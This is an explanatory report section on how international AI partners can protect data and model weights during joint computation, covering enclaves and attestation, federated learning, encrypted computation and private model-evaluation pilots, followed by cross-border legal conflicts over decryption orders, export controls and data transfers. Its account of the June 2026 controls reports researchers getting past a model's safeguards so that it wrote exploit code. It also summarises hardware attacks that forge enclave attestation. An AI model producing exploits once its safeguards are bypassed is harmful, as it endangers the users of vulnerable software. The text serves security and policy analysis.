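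Partners can use several methods to better protect data and models during joint computation. Confidential computing keeps decrypted data inside hardware designed to prevent the operator from reading it. Federated learning keeps each partner's data on its own systems and moves the model instead. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation let machines compute on data they cannot read. These methods slow computation by anywhere from a few percent to a factor of about 100,000.

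### Confidential computing and attestation

In the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When a job starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the job keeps in main memory. Engineers usually call the protected area an enclave, though it is far smaller than the Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 Standard, which are whole networks.

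Encrypted memory is not enough, because the software inside the enclave can read the data and might send them elsewhere. Before releasing anything, the owner needs to know exactly which software is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how attestation establishes this:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
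2. The processor signs a report containing these hashes, a random number that the data's owner has just supplied and a new public key created inside the enclave. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
3. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
4. If everything matches, the owner opens an encrypted connection using the enclave's public key. It then sends the data, or the key to an encrypted file that the machine already holds.
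5. The enclave runs the job, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A matching hash shows that the software is the version the owner approved, but not that it is safe. The owner also has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with that hash. This requires *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Auditors in Canada and Britain could then compile the code separately, and a mismatch in either result would expose a substituted program.

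This approach still requires some trust. Intel and AMD do not publish the code for the lowest layers of their processors, and a leak of a chip's secret numbers would break its guarantee. Trask and colleagues argue that if the approved software has no serious flaws, the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat the user. Both manufacturers are American, so this may reassure a partner worried about American intelligence agencies less than one worried about criminals.

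AI jobs also need protection on the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a mode that provides this protection. In this mode, the system encrypts the commands and data that pass between the main processor and the GPU. On the newer B200, it also encrypts traffic between GPUs.

### What confidential computing costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai report the most detailed recent measurements. They ran the same jobs on one machine with eight B200 chips, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measures how much confidential computing slowed a language model's answers on the older H100.

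| Task | Hardware | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests with a large model, tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, giving short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
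| Training with 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests | H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |

With encryption, calculations still run at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with about 185 commands per step, encryption lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Programmers can remove most of that delay by bundling commands together. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also cuts their bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 percent, which software cannot fix. Training slows down more than answering requests does because it involves a great deal of this traffic.

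A slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would extend a 30-day training run to 33 or 34 days. Many partnerships could accept that, but the figure comes from a single machine, and training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs in many machines. With the protection on, a B200 machine's network card cannot write directly to GPU memory, so the data must take a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. A newer hardware standard, TDISP, may eventually allow direct writes, but the machine they tested did not support it.

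Researchers also lose detailed GPU profiling, which Nvidia disables in this mode because precise timings could leak information about the data. A team trying to find out why its training code is slow would have to work with much less information, or debug the code on non-sensitive data first.

### When someone can open the machine

Memory encryption is much weaker against someone with physical access to the computer. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to the memory and equipment costing less than $1,000, the researchers recovered secret keys from protected areas, including the key used to authenticate an up-to-date Intel machine's attestation reports. They could then forge reports for software running without protection, and the forged setup also passed Nvidia's attestation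 check.

The weakness is in the processors' encryption hardware, so the researchers do not expect a software update to fix it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the research, places such attacks outside the scope of its protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Some attacks do not even require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

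RAND gives an amateur attacker at SL1 a budget of $1,000, so money is no longer much of an obstacle to a physical attack, but getting access to the machine still is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that computers in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. That helps against outsiders but not against a partner that owns the building. In the German example, confidential computing would protect well against a criminal in another country but rather poorly against the computing centre itself, if the centre was determined to cheat.

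Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check whether a machine is in a secure cloud site. A stricter option is to approve individual processors in known locations and refuse to send secrets to any others. For an international project, the host should ideally be an organisation that all partners trust and that has no use for the data or the model. If one partner must host the machines, the others could station their own staff there or inspect the servers for tampering.

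Security experts still rate confidential computing highly. *AI Security Priorities*, to which more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists contributed, ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures. It ranked lower for cost-effectiveness, behind cheaper projects such as a shared library of security tools and incident response plans. A tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights ranked eighth in importance and could help with the physical attacks that current processors do not stop.

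### Federated learning

Federated learning avoids pooling the data. A coordinator sends the current model to every site, and each site trains it on its own data. The sites send back *updates*, which record how much each weight changed. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more influence to sites with more data, and sends out the improved model for another round.

Federated learning suits hospitals whose records may not leave the country, but it uses a lot of bandwidth. Each update contains one number for every weight in the model. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, every site must send 14 gigabytes in every round, which takes about two minutes on a 1-gigabit-per-second line. With a trillion weights, it would take more than four hours. Sites can exchange updates less often, although the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

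Records can be exposed even if they stay at home, because an update can reveal the data behind it. For example, a very small model might multiply two measurements from one patient by two weights and add a constant. In standard training, the update to each weight is proportional to the model's error times the measurement, and the update to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If the patient's measurements are 3 and 5 and the error is 2, the site sends 6 and 10 for the weights and 2 for the constant. Anyone who sees the update can divide 6 and 10 by 2 to recover the measurements exactly.

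Real updates combine many records and training steps, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can still search by computer for records that would have produced the same update, and can sometimes reconstruct recognisable images or pieces of text.

### Hiding updates with secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates, and *secure aggregation* lets it compute that without seeing any single update. Each pair of sites agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, sites A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 7. A and B share a mask of 10, A and C share 4, and B and C share 6. If the first site in each pair adds the mask, A sends 17, B sends 1 and C sends −3. The masks cancel when the coordinator adds these numbers, leaving the correct total of 15.

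| Site | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10 and +4 | 17 |
| B | 5 | −10 and +6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | −4 and −6 | −3 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the coordinator gets the correct total of 15. Real systems choose masks from a huge range and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the true one. Each pair generates its masks from a short shared key, so the masks themselves add no network traffic.

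If a site drops out, the masks it shares with the other sites stay in the total. Suppose C loses its connection before sending anything. The coordinator adds 17 and 1 and gets 18, although A and B hold only 8 between them. The extra 10 is the sum of the masks they share with C. To prepare for this, each site splits its secret keys into pieces at the start and gives the pieces to the others. If enough sites remain, they can reconstruct C's masks, and the coordinator can subtract them.

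That repair could expose C's value if C was only slow and its −3 arrives after the others have revealed its masks. The coordinator could then add 10 to −3 and learn that C holds 7. To prevent this, the best-known protocol, which Google researchers published in 2017, also gives every site a private mask. The remaining sites help the coordinator remove either a site's private mask or its shared masks, but never both.

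Secure aggregation gives little protection in a partnership of two, because each site can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's. In a group of three, two sites that share their figures can work out the third's update in the same way. Adding random noise to the total limits what anyone can work out, but somewhat reduces accuracy. The coordinator also cannot inspect individual updates, so it may not notice a dishonest site's attempt to corrupt the model.

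The biggest limitation of federated learning for AI partnerships is that every site still receives the model. A project with ten sites has ten copies of the weights, and a thief needs to steal only one. Federated learning therefore suits modest medical models trained on confidential records, and models that the partners plan to publish, but it protects a frontier model poorly unless every site can meet SL4. Each site could train inside an enclave that hides the weights from its own staff, but those staff would have physical access to the machine, which could help them attack the enclave.

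Partners can use the same approach for testing. MedPerf, a platform from the industry group MLCommons, tests medical models on data that stay at the hospital or institute that holds them. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has since been used with encrypted medical imaging models in a protected Google cloud service.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The computer adds or multiplies encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can read. A foreign institute could encrypt its test questions and send them to an AI company, which would run its model on them without learning the questions or the answers. The weights would stay on the company's servers.

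Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so homomorphic encryption fits them in principle. Programmers approximate the remaining operations using addition and multiplication. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before the computer has to refresh it, and this step, called bootstrapping, is slow.

The largest models in recent tests have about 8 billion weights. *Cerium* (2025) reports the first encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, which processed a prompt in 43 seconds. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model read 128 private tokens (words or parts of words) in 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 would typically need a few hundredths of a second at most, so encryption makes the task several thousand times slower on a single chip.

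Those runs only processed the prompt. To write an answer, a system normally has to send the user an encrypted result for each new token, so that the user can decrypt it and choose the token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. On an H100, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each new token took 544 seconds. A 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours, including the prompt. Unencrypted GPT-2 produces a token in milliseconds, so the encrypted version is around 100,000 times slower.

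Training a language model repeats this kind of calculation on billions or trillions of tokens, so training under homomorphic encryption is far from practical at these speeds. Encryption alone also doesn't show the user which model answered, so a company could secretly run a better-behaved model than the one it had promised. Attestation addresses this problem, which is one reason to prefer an enclave for safety tests.

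### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation divides the work among computers that each see only part of every number. For example, a British agency that has recorded 12 incidents and an Australian one that has recorded 20 might want the total without disclosing their own figures. The British agency splits 12 into 5 and 7, and the Australian agency splits 20 into 3 and 17. One server adds 5 and 3 to get 8, the other adds 7 and 17 to get 24, and the two results add up to 32. In practice, the software picks the pieces at random from a very large range, so nobody can learn anything about the original number from one piece. With only two agencies, each could still work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

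Multiplying is harder because the servers have to communicate. Beforehand, they receive pieces of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal only the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*. These look random to anyone who does not know *a* and *b*. Each server then works out its piece of the answer from this formula:

*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*

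If *x* is 6, *y* is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the servers reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which are both 4. The formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42, the product of *x* and *y*. The servers can use each set of prepared numbers only once, so a large model needs a very large number of sets.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured the overhead using two servers with one GPU each. Processing 128 tokens with GPT-2 took 1.1 seconds, plus another second beforehand to prepare 12 gigabytes of single-use keys, and the servers exchanged almost 0.8 gigabytes. GPT-Neo, a larger model, took 5.1 seconds and needed 66 gigabytes of keys. The GPT-2 run was probably a few hundred times slower than an unprotected one. This is still much faster than homomorphic encryption on similar tasks, but it relies on stronger assumptions.

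Ma and colleagues assume that both servers follow the protocol and never pool the information they hold. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore make good hosts, at least for a third party's data. Neither could read the data alone, but they could read it if they agreed to combine their information. The basic design also assumes that the model is public. Hiding the weights too is possible but adds work.

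Distance also slows joint computation between international partners. For BERT-base, a small language model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds on their own equipment and projected 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network with a delay of 4 milliseconds. A message between London and New York takes about 35 milliseconds each way, so servers on opposite sides of the Atlantic would be considerably slower.

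Researchers have run models with 7 and 8 billion weights this way, but most evaluations use models no larger than about the size of BERT, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). PUMA, the first system to run a 7-billion-weight model, used three servers and took about five minutes per token. A project that needs only totals, averages or other simple statistics from several countries has much less to compute and can often use the method comfortably.

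Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that hiding prompts from a model's provider makes misuse harder to spot. They suggest limiting who can use such a service and how often, and checking the answers at points where authorised users decrypt them.

### Pilots of private model testing

Confidential computing has had the most relevant real-world trials, in which outside organisations tested AI models. An evaluator wants to hide its questions because a developer that sees them may train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons may also be sensitive in themselves. The developer does not want to hand over the model's weights.

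In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested an enclave with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for working with data that stay under their owner's control. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process. Each side first published a fake version of its asset. A researcher wrote the test code using the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then received the real assets, ran the code, released the result and shut down.

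The test used GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Lawyers and security staff would probably need far longer for a secret model, but they would not have to approve each question separately, so a test with thousands of questions need not take much more of their time.

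OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the British pilot did not protect anyone's real secrets. A second pilot did protect real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from an earlier generation, without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions.

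AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased MLCommons questions on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. In the Singaporean test, a government body examined a foreign company's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

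The 2026 pilot had to protect secret code as well as secret data. Both sides were meant to approve every program before it ran, but the code that operates Google's model is itself valuable. The PySyft method lets an owner hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include basic arithmetic, for example, but not functions that send data over a network.

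Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system from source, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These are serious weaknesses, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The questions were meant to be hidden from Google, so the usual argument for confidential computing, that the cloud operator has little reason to cheat, is weak here. Google also had physical access to machines that used Intel's TDX, one of the technologies that Chuang and colleagues defeated. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but a government with classified questions would want a neutral host and an independent attestation service. The British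 pilot was better in this respect, since Microsoft and Nvidia did the attestation and neither owned the model or the questions.

The Google pilot also used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need many GPUs, probably in several machines, and nobody has yet properly measured the slowdown at that scale. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

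For many tests, a monitored account would still be simpler, although it lets the developer see the questions. An enclave is worth the extra trouble when the questions are secret, or when testers need to examine a model's internal calculations and the developer will not send them a copy of the model.

### Choosing a method

Partners can combine these methods. Hospitals might use federated learning to keep records on their own systems, secure aggregation to hide their updates, and an enclave to run the coordinator. For joint training of a valuable model, confidential computing is the only one of the four methods that protects the weights at a tolerable speed, and it should run in a building that no likely thief controls. The table's slowdowns for the two cryptographic methods are rough comparisons with typical unencrypted speeds.

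| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Cost | Joint training | Evaluation | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Data and weights, from the machine's operator and remote intruders; weak against physical access | About 1–3% for tuned use; 10–13% for 16-bit training on eight GPUs; unmeasured across machines | Yes, at a trusted site | Yes; the best choice when both sides have secrets | Yes |
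| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Raw data and individual updates, from the coordinator and other sites; does not hide the model from the sites | Mainly network traffic: 14 GB per site per round for 7 billion weights | Yes, if every site may hold the model | Yes, if the sites with the test data may hold the model | Yes, especially for totals and averages |
| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and answers, from the server that runs the model | Several thousand to about 100,000 times slower | No, for language models | Only for small models or very short tests | Yes, for simple calculations |
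| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs, and in some designs weights, from each server, provided the servers do not collude | Hundreds to more than 10,000 times slower | No, for large language models | Only for small models | Yes; a good choice for joint statistics |

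## Conflicts between partner countries' laws

Even a host that every partner trusts must obey the government of the country it is in. Governments can also give orders to whoever holds the keys, writes the code or owns the model. The partners can therefore meet every technical requirement and still promise something that one partner country's law forbids.

Suppose an American company, a British laboratory and a German hospital agree that no third party will be able to read their shared files. The British government may be able to order the operator of their file service to keep a way to access them. European data-protection law may stop the hospital from sending records the American company needs. The American government may require the company to get a licence before foreigners, including its own foreign employees, can use its model.

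### Orders to decrypt

In Britain, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the authorities need a separate warrant to read anyone's data.

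That wording does not cover files that the partners encrypt before uploading them, because the operator did not apply the protection. The operator also has no key to remove it. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* also exempt telecoms operators from the main obligations if they serve 10,000 people or fewer and do not intend to serve more. A messaging server for 300 researchers is far below that threshold, but a cloud company or a large university's network may be above it.

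An older law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covers the British laboratory itself. Under it, the authorities can require anyone who holds a key to produce the readable information or, in special circumstances, the key. The laboratory therefore cannot promise never to decrypt a file for the British authorities, although it can promise that no third party holds a key.

Apple's dispute with the British government concerns Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the keys to iCloud accounts on users' own devices so that Apple cannot read the contents. Apple received a secret government notice and withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. The government refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served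 Apple with secret encryption notice*. The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

If a provider withdraws strong encryption in one country, it can probably read any folder that users there share with colleagues abroad. The foreign partners may not learn why, because the recipient of a notice needs the government's permission to reveal it. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress say that Britain let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but prohibited it from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress. A British partner may therefore be unable to fulfil a contract that obliges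 it to report every government demand. A safer clause would let any partner suspend transfers without giving a reason.

The British demand has also changed, and such an order could change several times during a five-year research project. In August 2025 the US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

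Chinese law gives the authorities wider powers with fewer independent checks. The Cryptography Law of 2019 lets companies and universities use commercial encryption and forbids officials to demand source code from its makers. But the Counter-Terrorism Law obliges telecoms and internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism investigations, and the Data Security Law of 2021 obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for a criminal or national security case. A Chinese partner that holds a key therefore cannot credibly promise to keep the encrypted data from its government.

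The Data Security Law also prohibits people in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official permission. If an American court ordered a university to produce a joint project's records, its Chinese partner might break the law by supplying them.

The European Union has no general law requiring companies to decrypt data. Its e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data, but the provider may supply it in encrypted form. Some national laws go further. In France, for example, a person who knows the key to encryption that may have been used in a crime can commit an offence by refusing to give it to the judicial authorities.

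The European Commission wants investigators to be able to read more encrypted data. Its June 2025 roadmap on lawful access includes plans for a study of technical options in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. The roadmap does not bind research projects, but partners signing a long contract should agree in advance to renegotiate their encryption terms if the law changes.

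### Licences for the encryption software

Export rules can apply to encryption software as well as to the files it protects. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists many products that encrypt data with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. The AES-256 cipher uses 256-bit keys. Wassenaar exempts software in the public domain and most mass-market products. Each member applies the list through its own laws, while China, which is not a member, licenses some encryption imports and exports separately. A device may therefore need clearance from both the American and Chinese governments.

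Most U.S. encryption exports rely on License Exception ENC, a standing permission with conditions. The table below simplifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules and the related treatment of published code.

| What an American team does | What it has to file |
|---|---|
| Publishes source code that uses standard encryption | Normally nothing |
| Works at a company and gives encryption tools to its own foreign employees, contractors or interns for internal use | Nothing |
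| Gives encryption tools to a private company headquartered in a listed allied country, for that company's own product development | Nothing |
| Exports an ordinary encryption product that it built | A self-classification report |
| Exports unpublished encryption source code or a specialised cryptographic library | A classification request, with a 30-day wait for some recipients |
| Releases encryption source code to a national of Iran, North Korea or Cuba | ENC does not apply, so it may need a licence |

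A team that only uses someone else's product can usually rely on the producer's classification. Researchers who write new encryption for joint computation have more to do, because BIS treats cryptography as "non-standard" if no recognised standards body has adopted it and nobody has published it. Publishing the method can take it out of that category, but a partner's security review might delay publication.

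Foreign public bodies also get less relief than companies. The exemption for product development covers commercial firms that no foreign government controls and individuals who are not acting for a foreign government. A government AI institute therefore does not qualify, and a public university might not either.

A classification request does not always delay the work. As soon as the team files the request, it can export unpublished encryption source code to non-government users, except in a few embargoed countries. It can also send most other encryption products to recipients in the listed allied countries. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based, reviews the request, which includes a technical questionnaire. A foreign partner that wants to keep its encryption design from American intelligence may object to the filing itself.

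Changing the algorithm in a product that BIS has classified can require a new classification request, though ordinary patches do not. A project planning to move to post-quantum cryptography should check whether it needs one before setting a deadline.

### Personal data that a foreign partner needs to read

EU data-protection law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a scheme for transfers to American companies because it found that US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, then issued recommendations on extra safeguards and finalised them in 2021.

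The board accepted encryption as an effective safeguard for stored data if the sender strongly encrypts the data before transferring it and the keys stay in Europe or another place with adequate protection. Only the sender or an organisation it trusts may control the keys. Under these conditions, a German hospital could keep an encrypted backup with an American cloud company.

The board reached the opposite conclusion for a foreign cloud company or other processor that needs to read the data. It could not envisage any technical measure that would solve the problem if the authorities in the processor's country have excessive powers of access. Encrypting the hospital's records in storage and transfer does not meet that objection if American researchers have to decrypt them to train a model.

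Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to produce data it controls, even from a server in Frankfurt. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order alone is not sufficient grounds for a transfer. If a hospital stores encrypted data with the provider and only the hospital has the keys, the provider can comply with the American order by handing over files it cannot read.

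Transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States have become easier since 2021. The US government limited some surveillance powers in 2022, and in 2023 the EU approved transfers to companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. Most American universities cannot join because the framework covers only organisations under certain regulators, so they have to use contracts and assess the risk themselves. The EU's top court struck down the framework's two predecessors, so a long project should not depend on it alone.

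It is unclear whether European regulators would accept an enclave in the United States, because the machine would still decrypt the data there, where someone could physically attack it. A hospital would face much less legal risk if it ran the enclave in Germany.

China requires a government security assessment before "important data" can be sent abroad, and personal data may need other approval. Since 2024, it has exempted data from academic cooperation that fall into neither category. Partners can therefore exchange ordinary benchmark results more easily than patient records, but they have to decide which data count as important before they send anything.

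### Rules about researchers' nationalities

The US deemed-export rule, which limits what foreign colleagues may see, treats permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. American employment law protects the same groups from many kinds of discrimination based on citizenship. An employer can therefore usually obey both laws by asking whether a person belongs to one of these groups, but an employer that accepts only citizens may break employment law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

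American export controls can conflict with discrimination law, and the conflict is harder to avoid outside the United States. If a British university receives export-controlled American code and has an Iranian researcher on the team, American law may require a licence before the researcher sees the code. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and contains no general defence for obeying a foreign regulation. The university could therefore face an American penalty for including the researcher or a British discrimination claim for excluding them.

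American rules give foreign employers some relief for permanent staff if they screen employees properly, but visiting students may not qualify. The university's best option is to ask for a licence that covers the whole team before it accepts the code. If it does not get the licence, it could decline the code or keep that part of the project in the United States.

The fundamental research exclusion lets much university research avoid the problem. It rests on a 1985 Reagan administration policy that remains in force. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) found signs that officials and legislators might narrow this protection. One bill would bar federal funding for fundamental research with a broad group of Chinese institutions. An amendment that Congress rejected or dropped from the 2026 defence act would have required universities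 to track some researchers after they left and report their later work with certain foreign organisations.

None of this had changed the export licensing exclusion by March 2026, when Mayer Brown published its analysis. Funders have mostly restricted openness through grant conditions, including bans on listed partners. A project can therefore be exempt from export licensing and still be ineligible for federal money.

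### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied nationality rules to finished AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

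Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that government and business users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Under the order, its British staff would have needed a licence to continue.

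The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger as far more serious. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

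The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. It had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that a restriction on every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

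Lawyers dispute whether US export control powers cover remote use of a model. The weights are the easiest part to control because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that employees who work directly with weights probably receive controlled technology. An ordinary user only sends a prompt and receives an answer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of hosted software as outside its controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology was not a release.

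Commerce could reply that a user can copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that this possibility should not make every answer from the model an export. It compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to the source code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, although an expert can sometimes recover the source code through similarly laborious work.

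Rozenshtein raises another argument for the government, that some answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop cyberattack software. That might justify controlling those answers, but the letter named the models and did not identify any such answers. In January 2026, the House passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether BIS already had it. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

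The objections to the order look strong for ordinary users but much weaker for a partner that receives the weights. Even a strong objection may not save a project, because the company has to comply with the order while the courts consider the objection.

Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26, allowing a set of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result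 a fragile truce.

Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That could make a future US order less disruptive for Americans, but it would not help foreign partners keep their access. A European partner would also need a valid reason under EU law to share its staff's nationalities, and a US order does not count as a legal obligation under that law.

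### Remote use of American chips

Five months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted some remote use of computing power through controls on the chips that supply it. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19. BIS had previously allowed data centres to sell computing time to customers who could not lawfully buy the chips, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

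A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them within a country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

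The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, and it can apply to chips already delivered. If a data centre later begins providing more than the threshold to a covered company, its owner or operator may need a licence. Centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case.

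Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100, so the threshold is a little over 3 percent of its capacity. If JUPITER's operator wanted to give a Chinese company access to more than that, it would probably need US government permission, even though the equipment is already in Germany. The rule is less clear about Chinese universities, because it refers to "companies" in some places and an "entity" in others.

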